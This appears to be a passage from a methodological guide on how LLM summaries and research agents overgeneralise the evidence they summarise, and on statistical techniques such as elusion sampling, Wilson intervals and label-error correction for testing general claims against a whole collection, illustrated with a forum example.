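- A specific or quantified result becomes a generic. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two given weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks had gone.
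- A past result becomes a present fact. Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats in one trial, and in ChatGPT-3.5's summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes advice. An abstract said its results supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

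Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had one of these kinds of conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries had one, per 100 abstracts, under each of three prompts. The first prompt only asked for a summary, the second told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
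| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The three worst models overgeneralised at rates from 26% to 73%. Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. Models also narrowed conclusions, but less often. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo broadened the conclusions of 41 of 200 abstracts and narrowed those of eight.

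Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries, but the share of summaries with one rises by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which corresponds to about 55% of the LLM summaries, or 2.7 times the experts' share.

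Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat products don't let users change this setting.

The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of overgeneralisation compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has established why. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the effect may resemble the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to. Chen and colleagues argue that a demand for accuracy pushes a model to sound certain, so it narrows the scope of its claims while raising their strength. But Chen and colleagues' own scheme counts dropping quantities and switching to the present tense as widening scope, and Peters and Chin-Yee mainly measured those changes. If the prompt had narrowed scope, Peters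 and Chin-Yee should have found fewer of them.

These results are for models from 2023 to early 2025 and do not cover search. Every model received the whole abstract or article, so the broadening happened entirely in the writing. A summary of 20 forum threads could have the same fault, in addition to any error from how the search selected the threads.

### Whether an abstract is a fair standard

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to comparing summaries with abstracts. An abstract is short and cautious, while the discussion section of the same article often makes much broader claims, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. He concludes that the study measures how closely a summary follows the wording of its source and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

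Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad conclusions are sometimes warranted and useful, and say they didn't judge whether any particular one was. Their standard is faithfulness to the text, so if a user asks only for a summary, changing the scope of a claim is a mistake even when the wider claim is true.

Grawitch is right about what the study can show, but its results also suggest that summaries don't have to broaden claims. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. However, those experts were writing for other doctors, and a press office might have broadened the claims more.

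Abstracts are not always cautious either, so a summary could match an abstract exactly and still go beyond the study. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts but in 88 of the 100 from general science journals, so the models had little to broaden there. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers began using LLMs.

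The objection matters less for the forum because no thread contains a considered conclusion about the forum as a whole. A general claim in the summary is therefore the model's own inference and needs justification.

### Current research agents

Grawitch also used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the study itself, and the summaries didn't reliably broaden its claims. A test on one article is too small to show that the problem has gone, and larger tests of recent systems suggest it hasn't.

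Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports. They call a conclusion smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for support, and another searches them for conditions, limits and contradictions. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. On one of their four sets of questions, ResearcherBench, the results were:

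| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The percentages may be too high. In a validation sample, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The measure also covers the strength of claims, not just their scope. Still, both Claude models did worse than both OpenAI models, which is a reason not to rely on the 2025 advice to choose Claude for this kind of work.

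One smoothed claim was that models built on self-attention, a common neural network design, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. In the evidence, these models had some advantages in particular comparisons, but some were larger than their rivals and overfitted more when data were scarce. Smoothing was more pronounced in answers to questions about which of two approaches was better and to requests for an overview of a topic. A question about what a forum is like is similar to a request for an overview.

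The agents had also read little of what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so both worked mostly from short search excerpts, much as a RAG system does. Singha Roy and colleagues had them write the reports again, with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more:

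| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| With instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| With full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| With both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

An instruction about how broadly to word claims can therefore help, even though a general instruction to avoid inaccuracies made older models' summaries worse. It helps most when the excerpts include the conditions and exceptions the model needs to mention.

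A smaller test suggests that a low temperature isn't enough. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trials at temperature 0, with a prompt that forbade information from outside the trial record. One annotator then scored 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on each of six qualities. The summaries scored lowest on avoiding claims that went beyond the data, at 1.55.

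### What citation checks miss

A claim can be too broad even when its citations fully support it. This is easy to miss with generics, which are claims with no quantity word such as "some" or "most". An excerpt in which one member mocks a beginner supports "some users are hostile to newcomers". If the summary's wording is "users are hostile", a checker can read that as "some users" and pass it, while the reader takes it to mean nearly everyone, and citing more hostile threads doesn't fix this.

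The largest check of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, shows what such checks measure. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had an LLM compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. It used five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
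| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page supports it | 7.0% |

Claims with the last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. The checker matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims, but no label covers claims that are broader than their source. "Vague" covers the opposite case, in which the source is less specific than the claim.

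In one of the study's printed examples, an overview said the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at 10:30 p.m. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only a typical length. Step 5 of the ladder check would flag the use of a 2025 time for 2026. The study labels the claim vague and counts it as consistent with its sources.

Figures from such checks also depend on the questions and the checker. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and estimated that the pages cited in its overviews supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. Their checker agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, and they corrected the estimate for the checker's errors. They also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported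 it.

A citation check can cover scope if its instructions include it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which works with medical guidelines, gives its judge a claim and the quotation behind it. If the quotation doesn't fully support the claim, the judge decides whether the claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. The same question suits the forum, where "users are hostile" overstates a real point. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) goes further and has the checker mark whether the evidence matches the claim in entity, quantity, population and time. If the match is unknown, the checker may not call the claim supported or refuted. Under that rule, the hostile excerpts would not settle a claim about "users of this forum".

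### Automatic detectors

Checking every sentence by hand is slow, so several tools look for overreach automatically. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system that writes medical reviews and scans its own drafts for twelve patterns of overreach. The last column adds an invented equivalent for the forum.

| Pattern | Medical example | On the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Causal wording without a randomised trial | "Smoking caused increased mortality" | "The new rules made members hostile" |
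| Going beyond the group studied | All cancer patients, from one type of breast cancer | All users, from 20 threads |
| Advice without the quality of the evidence | "Clinicians should prescribe" | "Beginners should post elsewhere" |
| Superlative without a source | "The most effective treatment" | "The most hostile forum online" |
| Certain wording for an uncertain result | "This clearly demonstrates" | "The threads prove" |
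| Conclusions about things nobody measured | Safety, from data on benefits | Motives, from posts |
| Ignoring variation | "Treatment consistently improves" | "Members are always hostile", despite four friendly threads |
| Treating statistical significance as importance | "Highly significant" | No close equivalent |
| Treating a lack of evidence as proof of absence | No difference in deaths, from two small trials | "Nobody has complained", from 20 excerpts |
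| Stressing one side | Much on benefits, one sentence on harms | Quoting only the hostile threads |
| Stretching the time | Long-term survival, from 12 months | "Has always been hostile", from one year |
| Comparing with something nobody studied | "Superior to standard chemotherapy" | "More hostile than other forums" |

The list makes a good checklist for a human reader, but it is unproven as a detector because Lin and Yeh haven't measured how many of its flags are right or how many overclaims it misses. Some patterns are marked by words such as "proves" or "should", but the forum sentence has no such words. To catch it, a tool needs information that the evidence came from 20 threads.

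Tools that look for lost words have the same difficulty. *FACTWASH* (2026) tests a detector for qualifiers that disappear when an AI rewrites a text. The detector had an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1 for dropped negations, which only a few words can express. It found only about half of the dropped hedges and attributions, which people can phrase in many ways. The test had two suitable cases of widened scope, too few to show whether the detector works on them.

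*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found no dedicated metric for overclaiming, so it relied partly on a tool that rates how certain a sentence sounds. Such a tool may miss differences in how broadly claims are worded, since "Users are hostile" and "members were hostile in 16 threads" may sound equally certain.

LLM judges can in principle compare a claim with its evidence, and Chen and colleagues tested seven of them on texts built for the purpose. They took claims that fitted their evidence and made one small change to each, such as widening the population or deleting a hedge. People confirmed that each change made the claim go too far. A good judge should then change its verdict. The table shows how often the judges did:

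| Change to the claim | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extending it to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Using a stronger quantity word | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restating one observation as a standing fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |

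Changes of format, style or word order that kept the meaning the same altered the judges' verdicts in only 3% to 8% of cases. But the judges missed most changes to the meaning, including seven in ten of those that widened the population, which is the error in the forum sentence. A judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a claim has the right scope.

Another type of detector asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers disagree. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is 0.61 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero and the detector flags nothing.

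*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly comparing repeated answers can fail. On a test of invented financial texts with easily confused names, when the model was wrong, all its sampled answers shared one meaning 99% of the time. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored 0.492 out of 1, no better than guessing (0.5). A variant that uses finer differences between answers scored 0.750. These errors involved confused facts, but the same weakness applies to claims that are too broad. A model given 16 hostile excerpts may well write "users are hostile" in all ten samples.

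### Rewriting a flagged claim

Many flagged claims are partly true, and a narrower sentence can keep the true part. The narrower sentence has what the model read as its subject, gives the number out of the total, and uses the past tense. It also includes the date and how the search found the material if they affect the meaning.

| Flagged claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Users of this forum are hostile to newcomers. | In 16 of the 20 threads that a search for hostility returned, members were hostile to newcomers. |
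| Arguments on this forum end when a moderator locks the thread. | In March 2024, a moderator locked one thread because two members kept arguing. |
| Beginners should ask their questions elsewhere. | In 16 of the 20 threads retrieved, beginners received hostile replies. |

The first rewrite includes the phrase "that a search for hostility returned" because without it, a reader could take 16 out of 20 as an estimate for the whole forum. The last rewrite drops the advice because the excerpts don't show that beginners fare better elsewhere.

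Sometimes the rewrite has to restore an alternative that the original excluded. In a report that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, an agent advised that a model that keeps learning should protect its old knowledge only softly, never by freezing parts of the model. The sources contained evidence that freezing also works. When given the full documents and the instructions, the agent kept the advice to protect old knowledge but listed both methods, and the judge's score fell from 4 to 1.

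Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could have their software add an instruction to report results in the past tense. They didn't test this, but the later study of readers gives it some support. Across all groups, readers rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics on how broadly they applied, and slightly higher on credibility. The past tense can also mislead, as one participant pointed out, because "was an effective treatment" could mean that the treatment no longer works.

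Adding "may" to every sentence doesn't narrow the claims, and it reduces their credibility. In the same study, hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower on credibility than generics. Participants disliked "might" in particular, and one remarked that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all". If every claim has the same hedge, the reader also can't tell a finding based on 9,000 threads from a guess based on two.

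Precise wording also makes summaries longer. When Singha Roy and colleagues used full documents and instructions, the resulting reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals. A summary can save space by stating once, at the top, that all its findings come from 20 threads selected by a search. But people copy single sentences out of summaries, so the claims readers are most likely to repeat should include their own numbers.

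A claim can also be narrowed too far. If a model has labelled all 10,000 threads and found 600 hostile ones, "6% of the threads were hostile" is broader than "some threads were hostile" and more useful, because it gives the reader the proportion.

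## Testing a general claim against the collection

A claim limited to the 20 threads the search returned may be accurate, but the person who asked usually wants to know about the whole forum. Answering that requires looking at threads the search didn't return. A random sample of 200 threads is enough to settle many general claims.

### Making the claim testable

Before looking at more threads, the tester has to decide what would make the claim true. For "Users of this forum are hostile to newcomers", that means fixing three things:

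- The feature: a thread is hostile if at least one member insults, mocks or dismisses a newcomer in it. A moderator who quotes an insult in a reprimand doesn't count.
- The unit: here the test counts threads.
- The threshold: "most threads" means more than 50%.

The claim becomes "More than half of the forum's 10,000 threads are hostile." Anyone who finds 50% too demanding can choose 20% instead, but they should set the threshold before seeing the result, because one chosen afterwards can make almost any claim pass.

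Counting views instead of threads can change the answer a lot. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of each day's views on the image-sharing site Pinterest that went to content breaking a given rule, since one post may get many views and another none. Suppose the forum's 600 hostile threads get 500 views each and the other 9,400 get 100 each. Hostile threads then make up 6% of the threads but get 24% of the views.

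The percentage also depends on which total is used. If only 2,000 threads involve a newcomer, and all 600 hostile threads are among them, newcomers meet hostility in 30% of the threads they take part in. Both 6% and 30% are correct, so a summary has to state which total it uses.

A count can test a claim about what most members do, because the claim is about a proportion, even though some qualitative researchers object to counting in interpretive work.

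### Searching for counter-examples

The easiest test is to search for evidence against the claim. For the forum, queries such as "welcome to the forum" or "thanks, that fixed it" could find newcomers who got help.

One friendly thread refutes "newcomers always get hostile replies", but refuting "most threads are hostile" takes thousands. If an exact search found 5,200 threads in which a newcomer thanks someone, and nearly all of a random sample of them were friendly throughout, the second claim would be very doubtful.

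Rare opinions that could serve as counter-examples can be hard to find among more common ones. For example, a summary of the most common opinions may not mention that a product catches fire, as Malon (2023) points out in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*. He suggests looking for faults among the negative statements first, or comparing every review with a statement of the specific risk.

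Software can do some of this automatically. When every document in a narrow group matches a pattern, Hasson and colleagues' system also counts the matches outside that group. If every thread on the beginners' board contained "read the rules first", the agent would learn how many threads on other boards contained it too, and would be less likely to treat the phrase as specific to beginners.

### Sampling what the search left out

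In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often after using search terms or software to find them in a very large collection. A standard way to check what the search missed is an elusion test, in which lawyers read a random sample of the documents they set aside. Elusion is the share of the set-aside documents that are relevant.

Berman (2026), in *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied*, describes an August 2026 federal ruling in a case where both sides accepted this test. The court refused to order a further check of documents already marked relevant, because rereading those can't show whether anything is missing. Parties don't always have to disclose their test results, though. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), a court declined to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for a document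 review.

Suppose someone draws 200 of the forum's 9,980 unretrieved threads at random, reads them and finds 12 hostile ones, or 6%. Another sample of 200 might contain nine or 15, so the result needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, introduced by Wilson in 1927, includes every true share p that fits the sample reasonably well. In about 95% of random samples of size n, the sample's share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The ends of the interval are therefore the two values of p that solve this equation:

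(0.06 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 200

Multiplying out gives 1.0192p² − 0.1392p + 0.0036 = 0. The solutions are 0.035 and 0.102, so the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%.

The unrounded limits correspond to 346 and 1,017 hostile threads among those not retrieved. Adding the 16 hostile threads that the search found gives 362 to 1,033, or 3.6% to 10.3% of the forum. The claim is true only if more than 5,000 threads are hostile, and even the upper limit is far below that.

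The claim also fails with the more generous total. If about 40 of the 200 sampled threads involve a newcomer, and the 12 hostile threads are among them, then 30% of newcomer threads are hostile, with a Wilson interval from 18% to 45%. That is a large share, but still less than half.

A much smaller random sample of 20 threads could have refuted the claim. If one of the 20 had been hostile, the interval for the share of hostile threads would have been 0.9% to 23.6%. The original search also returned 20 threads, but it did not select them at random.

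Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, which puts the sample's own share into the standard error. For 12 out of 200, it gives 2.7% to 9.3%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that it can be badly wrong for rare features. With a sample of 592 and a true share of 0.5%, the 95% interval contains the true share only 79.2% of the time. If the sample contains no cases, the interval shrinks to zero. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they prefer an easier method with very similar results. At the 95% level, a well-known version adds two cases and two non-cases to the counts before applying the textbook formula. This turns 12 out of 200 into 14 out of 204 and gives 3.4% to 10.3%.

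#### What the elusion figure does not show

A low elusion rate doesn't mean the search found most of the relevant documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review sets aside 900,000 documents, and 5% of those are relevant, so it misses 45,000 relevant documents and its recall is only 55%. On the forum, 6% elusion implies the search found 16 of roughly 615 hostile threads, a recall of 2.6%.

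Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that lawyers and vendors exaggerate how precisely samples can measure recall. A random sample of 385 documents gives a margin of about five percentage points for a simple share, but the margin for recall can be several times larger. Even with 200 threads, the forum's recall could be from 1.5% to 4.4%, taking the Wilson limits at face value. This uncertainty matters to a lawyer who has to reach a recall target, but it doesn't make the claim about hostility any better supported.

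They also warn that knowing how someone has already labelled a document can influence a reader's own judgement. A tester who knows that the search retrieved none of the 200 threads may expect them to be friendly. It is better to mix in the 20 retrieved threads and hide which are which, then compute the elusion rate from the 200 alone.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many threads. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. A sample of that size would be larger than necessary for testing whether most threads are hostile, but too small for measuring a feature found in one thread in 1,000.

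### When the sample contains no cases

A claim such as "nobody has ever complained about the moderators" needs a different calculation, because the sample may contain no complaints at all. If a share p of the threads contain a complaint, a random thread has a probability of 1 − p of containing none. For n random threads, the probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies:

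(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 200 random threads contain no complaints about the moderators, the 95% upper limit on the share of threads with such complaints is about 3/200, or 1.5%. On a forum of 10,000 threads, that limit is 150 threads. Lowering it to ten would require 3,000 random threads without a complaint. The test can therefore support "complaints about the moderators are rare", but not "nobody has ever complained".

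The rule doesn't work for excerpts picked by relevance. If someone retrieves the 200 threads closest to "complaints about moderators" and finds no complaints in them, the 1.5% limit doesn't follow, because the derivation assumes that each thread had the same chance of selection. The result may be stronger evidence than a random sample would give if the search is good, or much weaker if it is bad. Nobody can calculate a limit from the result without knowing how strongly the search favours threads with complaints, which is the r in the selection formula.

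The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every complaint in the sample. If a model labels the threads and catches only half the complaints, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

### Labelling every document and correcting for errors

A model can label all 10,000 threads at modest cost, which removes sampling error. It still mislabels some threads, and these mistakes don't cancel out just because there are many threads.

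Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of hostile threads that the model flags as hostile, and specificity is the share of other threads that it correctly leaves unflagged. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%, the forum's threads divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Not hostile | 470 | 8,930 | 9,400 |
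| Total | 1,010 | 8,990 | 10,000 |

The model flags 10.1% of the threads, although only 6% are hostile. Nearly half of its flags are wrong because the 5% error rate applies to the non-hostile threads, which outnumber the hostile ones almost 16 to 1.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM labels, starting from the two ways in which a thread can get a flag:

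flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the forum, this is (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.051 / 0.85, which is exactly 6%.

Nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a group of items that people have also labelled, which reintroduces sampling error. With 200 non-hostile threads in the calibration set, an estimated specificity of 95% could easily be 92% or 98%. The corrected share would be 2.6% at a specificity of 92% and 9.2% at 98%. That range is about as wide as the interval from reading 200 random threads, even though the model has labelled all 10,000.

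False positives matter especially when the feature being measured is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. On the forum, the false positive rate is about half of the measured share.

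The correction also has limits that depend on the labeller:

- A weak labeller makes it unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the interval can become much wider when the bottom of the fraction is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 50%, the bottom is zero and the flags contain no information.
- A labeller that flags nothing leaves nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in a set of transactions handled by AI agents. In one part of the test it flagged none, and no formula could recover the true rate from that.
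- The error rates have to apply to the whole collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 hand-labelled pairs, finding a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. On the forum, a model might misread the in-jokes on one board more often than plain insults on another, so the calibration threads should be a random sample from the forum itself.

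### Using a small hand-labelled sample

Two newer methods do not assume constant error rates. Both combine a model's labels for the whole collection with hand labels for a random sample of it.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, measures how far off the model is on the random part and subtracts that from its overall figure. For the forum, it could work like this:

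1. The model labels all 10,000 threads and flags 10.1%.
2. A person labels 200 random threads without seeing the model's labels, and finds 12 hostile ones. The model flagged 20 of the same 200, so it overstated the share by eight threads in 200, or four percentage points.
3. Subtracting four points from 10.1% gives an estimate of 6.1%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the person disagree. Suppose the model caught 11 of the 12 hostile threads and flagged nine others by mistake. The margin is then 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the textbook interval from the person's 200 labels alone. The model's labels for the other 9,800 threads add almost no precision, because its false alarms are nearly as common as hostile threads.

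Better predictions can greatly reduce the amount of hand labelling needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of galaxies, using computer vision to predict which ones had spiral arms. They needed 189 hand labels to establish that more than 20% had them, compared with 449 without the predictions. Across six applications, the reduction ranged from 15% to 60%. In every application, treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true value.

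The original method can do worse than hand labels alone if the predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to their quality. For a share, its estimate is:

hand-labelled share + λ × (model's share in the whole collection − model's share in the hand-labelled sample)

When λ is 0, the method does not use the model, and when λ is 1, it is the same as the original method. The software picks the value that gives the narrowest interval. For the forum, λ would be a little over 0.5, and the margin would fall to about 2.4 percentage points.

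Design-based supervised learning does the same job for a wider range of questions, such as whether hostility is related to a thread's age or board. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, first train a small statistical model to predict the hand labels from the LLM's labels and other facts about each document. They then adjust each document's value:

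adjusted value = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / probability of hand-labelling

The second part applies only to documents that a person labelled. If each thread has a 2% chance of selection, every error found counts 50 times, to account for similar errors in the unchecked threads. The method works even when the LLM's errors follow a pattern, as long as the researchers know each document's chance of selection and no chance is zero.

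Egami and colleagues tested this on 17 sets of texts, using 100 hand labels for each. Three of the results were:

| Task | LLM's accuracy | Bias without correction (percentage points) | Bias with correction | 95% intervals containing the truth, without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.6% | 96.2% |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 67.2% | 94.0% |
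| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The LLM, Flan-UL2, is old, and current models label text much more accurately, but a correction is still needed. In the team's simulation with 90% accurate labels, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the truth only 40% of the time. A correction can also work with fewer hand labels, although less reliably. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 hand labels, the intervals contained the truth more than 86% of the time on every task.

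Both methods treat the hand labels as correct. If two careful readers disagree about which threads are hostile, a correction only brings the estimate closer to the opinion of whoever labelled the sample.

### Sampling small groups separately

A simple random sample may contain too few members of a small group. If the beginners' board has 1,000 of the forum's 10,000 threads, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 of them. If four of those are hostile, the interval for the board's hostile share runs from 8% to 42%, which is too wide to be of much use.

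Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each group. With 100 threads from each board, the results might be:

| Board | Threads on the board | Hostile threads in a sample of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' | 1,000 | 20 | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| Technical | 9,000 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the beginners' board is very probably the more hostile of the two. Weighting each board by its size gives a figure of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6% for the whole forum. Dividing the 24 hostile threads by the 200 sampled would give 12%, which is too high because the sample heavily overrepresents beginners' threads.

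The groups can also come from a model's labels. A person could check 100 of the 1,010 threads that the model flagged and 100 of the 8,990 that it didn't. If the model performs as described above, the margin of error for the whole forum would be roughly 1.7 percentage points, about half the margin from 200 threads chosen at random. The unflagged group needs care, though, because each hostile thread found there adds almost one percentage point to the estimate.

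Dobi and colleagues take this further by giving each post its own chance of selection, which is higher for posts with many views or a high score from a model that predicts rule-breaking. Each sampled post is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the result isn't distorted because these posts are overrepresented. The same daily sample also provides figures for different countries and parts of the site. Stratifying isn't always worth the effort, and Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, recommend a simple random sample for most final checks of legal reviews.

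### Scoring every sentence of a summary

A prevalence score tests each general claim in a summary against the whole collection. For each sentence in the summary, a model checks which reviews or threads imply it, and the score is the share that do. If 30 of 100 hotel reviews imply "the rooms are noisy", the sentence scores 0.30.

Malon's version averages the scores of all the sentences in a summary. A sentence scores zero if an earlier one implies it, since otherwise a summary could score well by repeating the most popular opinion. A sentence also scores zero if it follows from the mere fact that someone bought the product, as "it is a shoe" does for a pair of trainers.

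He applied the score in 2023 to summaries of Amazon reviews, with eight reviews per product:

| Kind of summary | Average prevalence score |
|---|---|
| Sentences chosen to maximise the score | 0.47 |
| Written by people | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Best existing system | 0.20 |
| Random sentences from the reviews | 0.18 to 0.19 |

On average, the human-written summaries reached 47% of the score that Malon showed was possible. He suggests that people can't remember, compare and count so many opinions at once. That may be partly why, but the comparison favours the top row, because the model that scored the summaries also guided the choice of sentences. The model was also imperfect, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) of 80%. Some of the chosen sentences contained little information, such as one that called a camera handle a "handy little item".

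The systems in that test are now out of date, and later work has broadened the goal. The 2026 work by Agrawal and colleagues on the spread of opinion accounts for disagreement as well as support. A prevalence score counts only support, so a sentence that 30% of reviews imply and 60% contradict gets the same score as one that 30% imply and none contradict.

To score the forum summary, someone first has to reword each claim so that a single thread can support it, as in "a member was hostile to a newcomer here". With perfect labels, that sentence would score 0.06. A random sample of 200 threads gives an estimated score for every sentence in the summary, so the check doesn't have to cover the whole forum.

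### People who are not in the collection

All of these tests describe only the documents in the pool being sampled. In the lawsuit that Berman describes, one side also wanted to test documents that the other had never collected for review. The court refused because the parties had already agreed to sample those documents before the review began. The forum's equivalents are deleted threads and private boards, which can also be sampled if the moderators still have them.

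The forum's threads contain no evidence about the views of members who never post. Suppose the forum has 50,000 registered members, of whom 3,000 have posted, and 300 of those have been hostile to a newcomer. Then 0.6% of members have posted something hostile. But "users are hostile" may also mean that they dislike newcomers. Even if everyone who posts reveals exactly what they think, the share of members who dislike newcomers could be anywhere from 0.6%, if none of the 47,000 silent members do, to 94.6%, if all of them do.

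Reading more threads doesn't narrow that range. The forum's owner could survey a random sample of members, though the people who answer might differ from those who don't. The survey would also miss newcomers who read a few hostile replies and left without registering.

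## Summaries of interviews, communities and bodies of writing

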